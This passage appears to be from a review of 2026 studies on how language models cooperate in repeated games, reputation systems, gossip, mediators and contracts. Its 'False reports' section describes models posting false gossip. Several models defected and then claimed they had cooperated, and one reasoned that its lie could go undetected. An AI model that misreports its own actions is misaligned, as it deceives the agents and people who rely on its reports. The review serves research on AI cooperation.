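| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The three most cooperative models in the table nearly always answered defection with defection. Affonso compares Claude's play to tit-for-tat and calls the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders, like grim trigger. These figures can't distinguish the two strategies, because both defect right after a defection and differ only in what they do once the partner cooperates again. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, cooperated more often after a defection (22 per cent) than after cooperation (14 per cent), which would reward a partner for defecting.

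Cooperation also changed between model generations. It fell from 50 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI's decline may partly reflect model size, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 per cent of the time. Comparisons between large and small models are also uneven, because sixteen models, mostly small ones, played one another as well as fixed strategies, while nine larger ones played only fixed strategies, with a single trial of each combination. The difference in opponents could affect the results, because a model that reciprocates will cooperate more with more cooperative partners.

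Self-interested players who reason backwards from a known last round defect throughout, so GPT-5 Nano's record doesn't show that it would defect in an open-ended game. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 per cent of last rounds. Affonso suggests that Claude values cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that it may not have reasoned backwards from the last round. Claude's usual responses would produce about the same last-round rate if its partners had cooperated in 59 per cent of ninth rounds, so there is little sign that it treated the last round differently.

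### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several mechanisms that can make cooperation an equilibrium. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They told every model to maximise its own points.

The models played four games. The prisoner's dilemma was equivalent to a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. In the public goods game, three players decided whether to contribute to a pot that grew by half before they shared it equally. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each named a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers differed, the player who named the lower number received that number plus 2, and the other received the lower number minus 2. In the trust game, one player decided whether to invest more money with another, who decided at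 the same time whether to share the returns.

Under repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 and saw one another's last three moves. Under reputation, partners changed every round, and a player saw what its new partner had done in the last three rounds. In a second version, players also saw how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.

A mediator makes moves for players who choose to delegate to it. Suppose Ruth and her neighbour can use one that cooperates for both if both delegate, but defects for anyone who delegates alone. If he delegates, she gets 2 points by delegating too and 0 by defecting. If he doesn't, she gets the same payoff from delegating as from defecting. So delegating is never worse for her than defecting, even if they play only once.

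A contract changes the payoffs by moving points between the players. Suppose each player who cooperates collects 1.5 points from the other. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each keeps 2 points. If only Ruth cooperates, she ends with 0.5 and her neighbour with 1.5. Each player therefore earns more by cooperating, whatever the other does. Any payment above c makes cooperation the better choice, just as compensation above c deters a deliberate defection.

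In the experiment, the models wrote the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposed one, all the players voted, and they then decided whether to use the winning proposal. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, from 0 per cent if everyone defected to 100 per cent if everyone cooperated.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
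|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | Not computed |
| Reputation, with earlier partners | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | Not computed |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Contracts and mediators did best on average, but they need someone to enforce the contract or carry out the mediator's plan, and the experiment provided that. Repetition and reputation need only information about past moves.

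The models usually designed workable proposals. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, the mediators they designed made delegating an equilibrium 80 to 89 per cent of the time. Mediators did worse than contracts partly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator that had won the vote.

Contracts can also divide the gains unequally. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have earned if nobody had contributed. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 that full cooperation gives each player. Both figures varied a lot between runs.

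The last column shows what happened when Tewolde and colleagues simulated users gradually switching to whichever models earned more. This removed the few remaining cooperators when there was no mechanism, but with repetition it raised the average from 59 to 99 per cent, probably because reciprocating models earn most when they meet one another and so gain more from cooperation as they spread. The simulation only changed the shares of six existing models, so it doesn't show whether cooperation would survive a new model trained to exploit them.

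### Why reputation did worse than repetition

The models achieved 59 per cent of the possible gain under repetition and 32 per cent under reputation. The set-up may explain part of the difference. Two models that fall into mutual defection under repetition harm only each other, whereas under reputation all the models meet in one population, so a few defectors can affect everybody's record.

The models also treated records much as image scoring does, defecting against 80 to 100 per cent of partners who had defected in the previous round. A model that refuses a defector will then look like a defector to its next partner. Surprisingly, the models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet.

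Average gains fell from 32 to 23 per cent when players were also given information about earlier partners, although in theory this should help by letting them excuse justified defections. Tewolde and colleagues conclude that the extra information did more harm than good, but most of the fall came from the trust game. When they repeated the comparison in the prisoner's dilemma, with five combinations of history length and continuation probability, the average payoff was 1.44 points a round both with and without the extra information. It is safer to conclude only that these models didn't benefit from knowing about earlier partners.

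They also responded oddly to the continuation probability, δ. The next table shows the share of the possible gain in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Mechanism | δ = 0.7 | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 86% | 77% | 84% |
| Reputation | 54% | 41% | 32% |
| Reputation, with earlier partners | 47% | 36% | 41% |

A higher δ means a longer expected game, which should make cooperation more attractive. Under the simpler version of reputation, however, cooperation became rarer as δ rose, and under repetition it changed little. All three values of δ are above the equilibrium threshold of one half, but experienced human players cooperate more as δ rises even above their threshold. The models' weak response to δ under repetition resembles that of people playing their first repeated game.

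### Gossip among agents that never meet again

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had more success with indirect reciprocity by letting agents talk about one another. Nine agents played a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. In each of 36 rounds, one agent could help another. No pair met twice, and each agent was a donor only four times. Only the recipient saw what the donor had done.

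In the gossip version, called ALIGN, the recipient then posted a public message about the donor, in its own words and in one of five tones ranging from praise to harsh criticism. Later donors could read every earlier message. The table shows how often donors helped. In the first, second and last columns, the prompts described the game as endless, with a discount factor of 0.99. In the last column, donors could also report on their own actions.

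| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round | Gossip and self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% | 0% | 73% |
| GPT-4o Mini, chat | 36% | 99% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, chat | 8% | 60% | 0% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, chat | 0% | 94% | 54% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini, reasoning | 0% | 98% | 2% | 94% |
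| Kimi-K2, reasoning | 0% | 73% | 0% | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 0% | 69% | 0% | 0% |

Gossip raised cooperation in every model. With gossip available, the models Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models did not cooperate more than the chat models, but they almost completely stopped cooperating when it was not in their interest. GPT-4o Mini kept cooperating even when the last round was known.

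The discount factor had a similar effect. In theory, reputation can sustain cooperation in this game once the discount factor reaches c/b, which is 0.2 here. DeepSeek's reasoning version never helped at 0.1, helped 80 per cent of the time at 0.5 and always helped at 0.99. GPT-4o Mini helped at least 99 per cent of the time at all three values.

The reasoning models may not have worked out the incentives unaided, because the standard prompts described the agents as rational and self-interested, explained how to look for an equilibrium, and recommended backward induction for games with a known end. The researchers removed this advice only in endless games. DeepSeek's reasoning version and o4-mini still cooperated in every round without it, but Kimi-K2's cooperation rate fell from 73 to 46 per cent.

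### False reports

Gossip can sustain cooperation only if enough of it is true. Some models posted false messages though nobody had told them to. Gemini once praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had defected, and Qwen once condemned a cooperator as a defector.

Zhu and colleagues also added two agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely accused the rest. Most models still earned more than these colluders. The other agents could compare the false messages with their own experience and with reports from the colluders' victims.

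Letting donors report on their own actions did more damage. Recipients could still report what had happened, so a careful reader did not need the donors' claims. Yet cooperation fell from 94 to 15 per cent for Llama, from 73 to 22 for Kimi-K2 and from 69 to 0 for Qwen. These three models often defected and then said they had cooperated. In one case, Qwen reasoned that the recipient's report would contradict its own, but that in the first round nobody could be sure which to believe. The researchers conclude that gossip is generally robust to such lies, but that holds for only five of the eight models.

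### Is defection the only equilibrium without gossip?

Zhu and colleagues also claim to prove that universal defection is the only subgame perfect equilibrium when actions stay private. They argue that only the recipient sees what the donor did, so nobody else can respond to it, and that the recipient will never meet the donor again. Helping would then lower the donor's payoff by c and bring nothing in return.

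The argument leaves out contagious punishment, which can deter defection in a small, patient group. People pass a defection on in response to what happens to them, so they don't need to see the first refusal. The defection can come back to the original donor through a third person, even if the donor never meets the first victim again.

The proof also assumes an endless game in which no pair meets twice, which is impossible with nine agents because they can form only 36 pairs. Universal defection without gossip is certainly an equilibrium, and the reasoning models played it, but the proof doesn't rule out other equilibria. The agents would find it hard to arrive at contagion on their own, since all of them would have to expect it.

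The proof that gossip can sustain cooperation also has a gap. In its proposed equilibrium, donors refuse anyone whom a recipient has reported as a defector, and recipients always report truthfully. A donor who refuses a defector would therefore be reported as a defector herself. With b = 5, c = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, she would do better to help him, as under image scoring. A norm that excuses such refusals would remove this problem.

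### How language models judge others

Pires and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, asked 21 models to judge people who had helped or refused to help others. The models largely agreed when the recipient had a good reputation, but differed over help given to someone with a bad one, as the common norms also do. Agents in one population that run on different models may therefore disagree about the same act, and this kind of disagreement makes stern judging fail when opinions are private.

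In a version of the gossip experiments where both players chose moves at once, reasoning models used a negative tone after about 43 per cent of defections and chat models after 38 per cent. A neutral message can still warn others that someone defected, so these rates don't show that the models were lenient. How donors respond to the warning matters more. When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always defected, the others helped it less and less as reports accumulated.

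Recent models show little sign of being too forgiving. The most cooperative models in Affonso's comparison cooperated after fewer than one in ten defections, and those that Tewolde and colleagues tested cooperated with at most one in five partners who had just defected. Neither result shows how readily the models resume cooperation with a partner who has reformed.

### Learning what a reputation means

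The agents that gossiped didn't have to learn what praise or criticism meant. Zhu and colleagues tested how much this helped by replacing messages with a single digit, 0 or 1. o4-mini cooperated 99 per cent of the time when the prompts explained that 1 meant approval, but only 20 per cent of the time when they didn't explain the digits. Several other models also cooperated much less without the explanation. The researchers accept that cooperation in their experiments may depend partly on ideas about reputation that the models learned from human writing.

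*The Reciprocity Gradient* deals with the harder case in which agents have to learn reputation-based cooperation from payoffs alone. A simple calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose a share s of donors help only people with a good reputation, the rest ignore reputation, and donors know a recipient's reputation with probability q. Helping someone costs Ruth c now and raises her expected return from the next donor by sqb. It pays only if

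s > c/(qb).

With b = 3, c = 1 and q = 0.9, each donor learns from her own payoffs to stop helping unless at least 37 per cent of donors already take account of reputation. Language models can start above this threshold because they have learned from human text to treat helpful people well. Agents that start without this habit need another way to reach the threshold.

### Longer memories and less cooperation

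Direct reciprocity needs memory, but more memory can harm cooperation. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play together for up to 500 rounds, with a 99 per cent chance of another round after each one. They told the models to aim for the highest long-run total and varied how many past rounds each could see. The table gives examples from seven models and four games.

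| Game | Model | Cooperation, 2 rounds visible | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | GPT-OSS-20B | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Llama 4 Scout | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public goods | GPT-OSS-120B | 75% | 23% | 4% |
| Public goods | Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Traveller's dilemma | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 89% | 35% | 8% |
| Trust game | Gemma 3 12B | 51% | 32% | 10% |

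Liu and colleagues report that longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. Some of these declines were small, such as Mistral-7B's drop from 38 to 35 per cent in the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models almost always cooperated at every history length of one round or more, so their histories contained hardly any defections.

The harm came from what the history contained. When the researchers showed models 80 rounds of the trust game but replaced 78 of them with invented mutual cooperation, cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so the length of the prompt was not the main cause. Ordinary reciprocity would also produce this recovery, since the models now had a record of cooperation to return.

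A short memory works as a kind of forgiveness. An agent that sees only the last two rounds has no evidence of a defection three rounds ago, so a few defections can't affect its play for long. People with longer memories can choose to be lenient. In Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment, many players kept count of defections so that they could avoid retaliating for the first one. The language models could have used their longer records in the same way, but many retaliated more.

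Reasoning in writing before each move often made this worse. With 80 visible rounds, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated every time in one game when it gave only its decision, and 7 per cent of the time when it first explained its thinking. This is an extreme case, because the researchers picked the game with the largest effect for each model. They suggest that written reasoning gives a model more chances to list past defections and use them to justify another.

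They also trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning that looked ahead to future rounds. All the examples came from the public goods game, but with 80 visible rounds the model cooperated at least 96 per cent of the time in all four games. Before training, the rate in the trust game had been 35 per cent. The researchers selected the examples for their reasoning, not the final move, but 98 per cent ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. Two copies of a model that always cooperates would achieve the same results, and a defector could exploit either one.

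### Weaknesses the experiments share

Small changes to a prompt can change the result, as the unexplained digits and the self-reports did. The instructions also matter. Telling a model to maximise its own points makes the experiment a cleaner test of incentives, but many deployed agents will have broader instructions. Affonso planned to test other descriptions of the games and other stated goals, but did not do so on a large scale.

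The games are also familiar from textbooks and research papers that models probably saw in training. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that this familiarity helped their models in the prisoner's dilemma, the game in which the models did best overall. The researchers hid the game's name and used neutral labels for the moves, but a model could still recognise the payoffs. Zhu and colleagues named the donation game and the prisoner's dilemma in their prompts. A model that repeats a standard analysis of a known game might do worse in an unfamiliar negotiation with the same incentives.

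Most of the games were short and were run only a few times. Tewolde and colleagues ran games of 15 rounds and repeated each combination three times. The 500-round games also had only three runs per setting, and their outcomes varied more when histories were long. Differences between individual models are therefore less certain than the broad effects of gossip or repeated play. These differences may also soon be out of date, since Affonso found large changes from one generation to the next and developers have already released successors to many of these models.

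None of these four studies from 2026 made intended moves fail at random. Forgiveness is most valuable when a defection may have been an accident. Without such errors, a model that retaliates after every defection may be responding correctly to a partner who defected on purpose.
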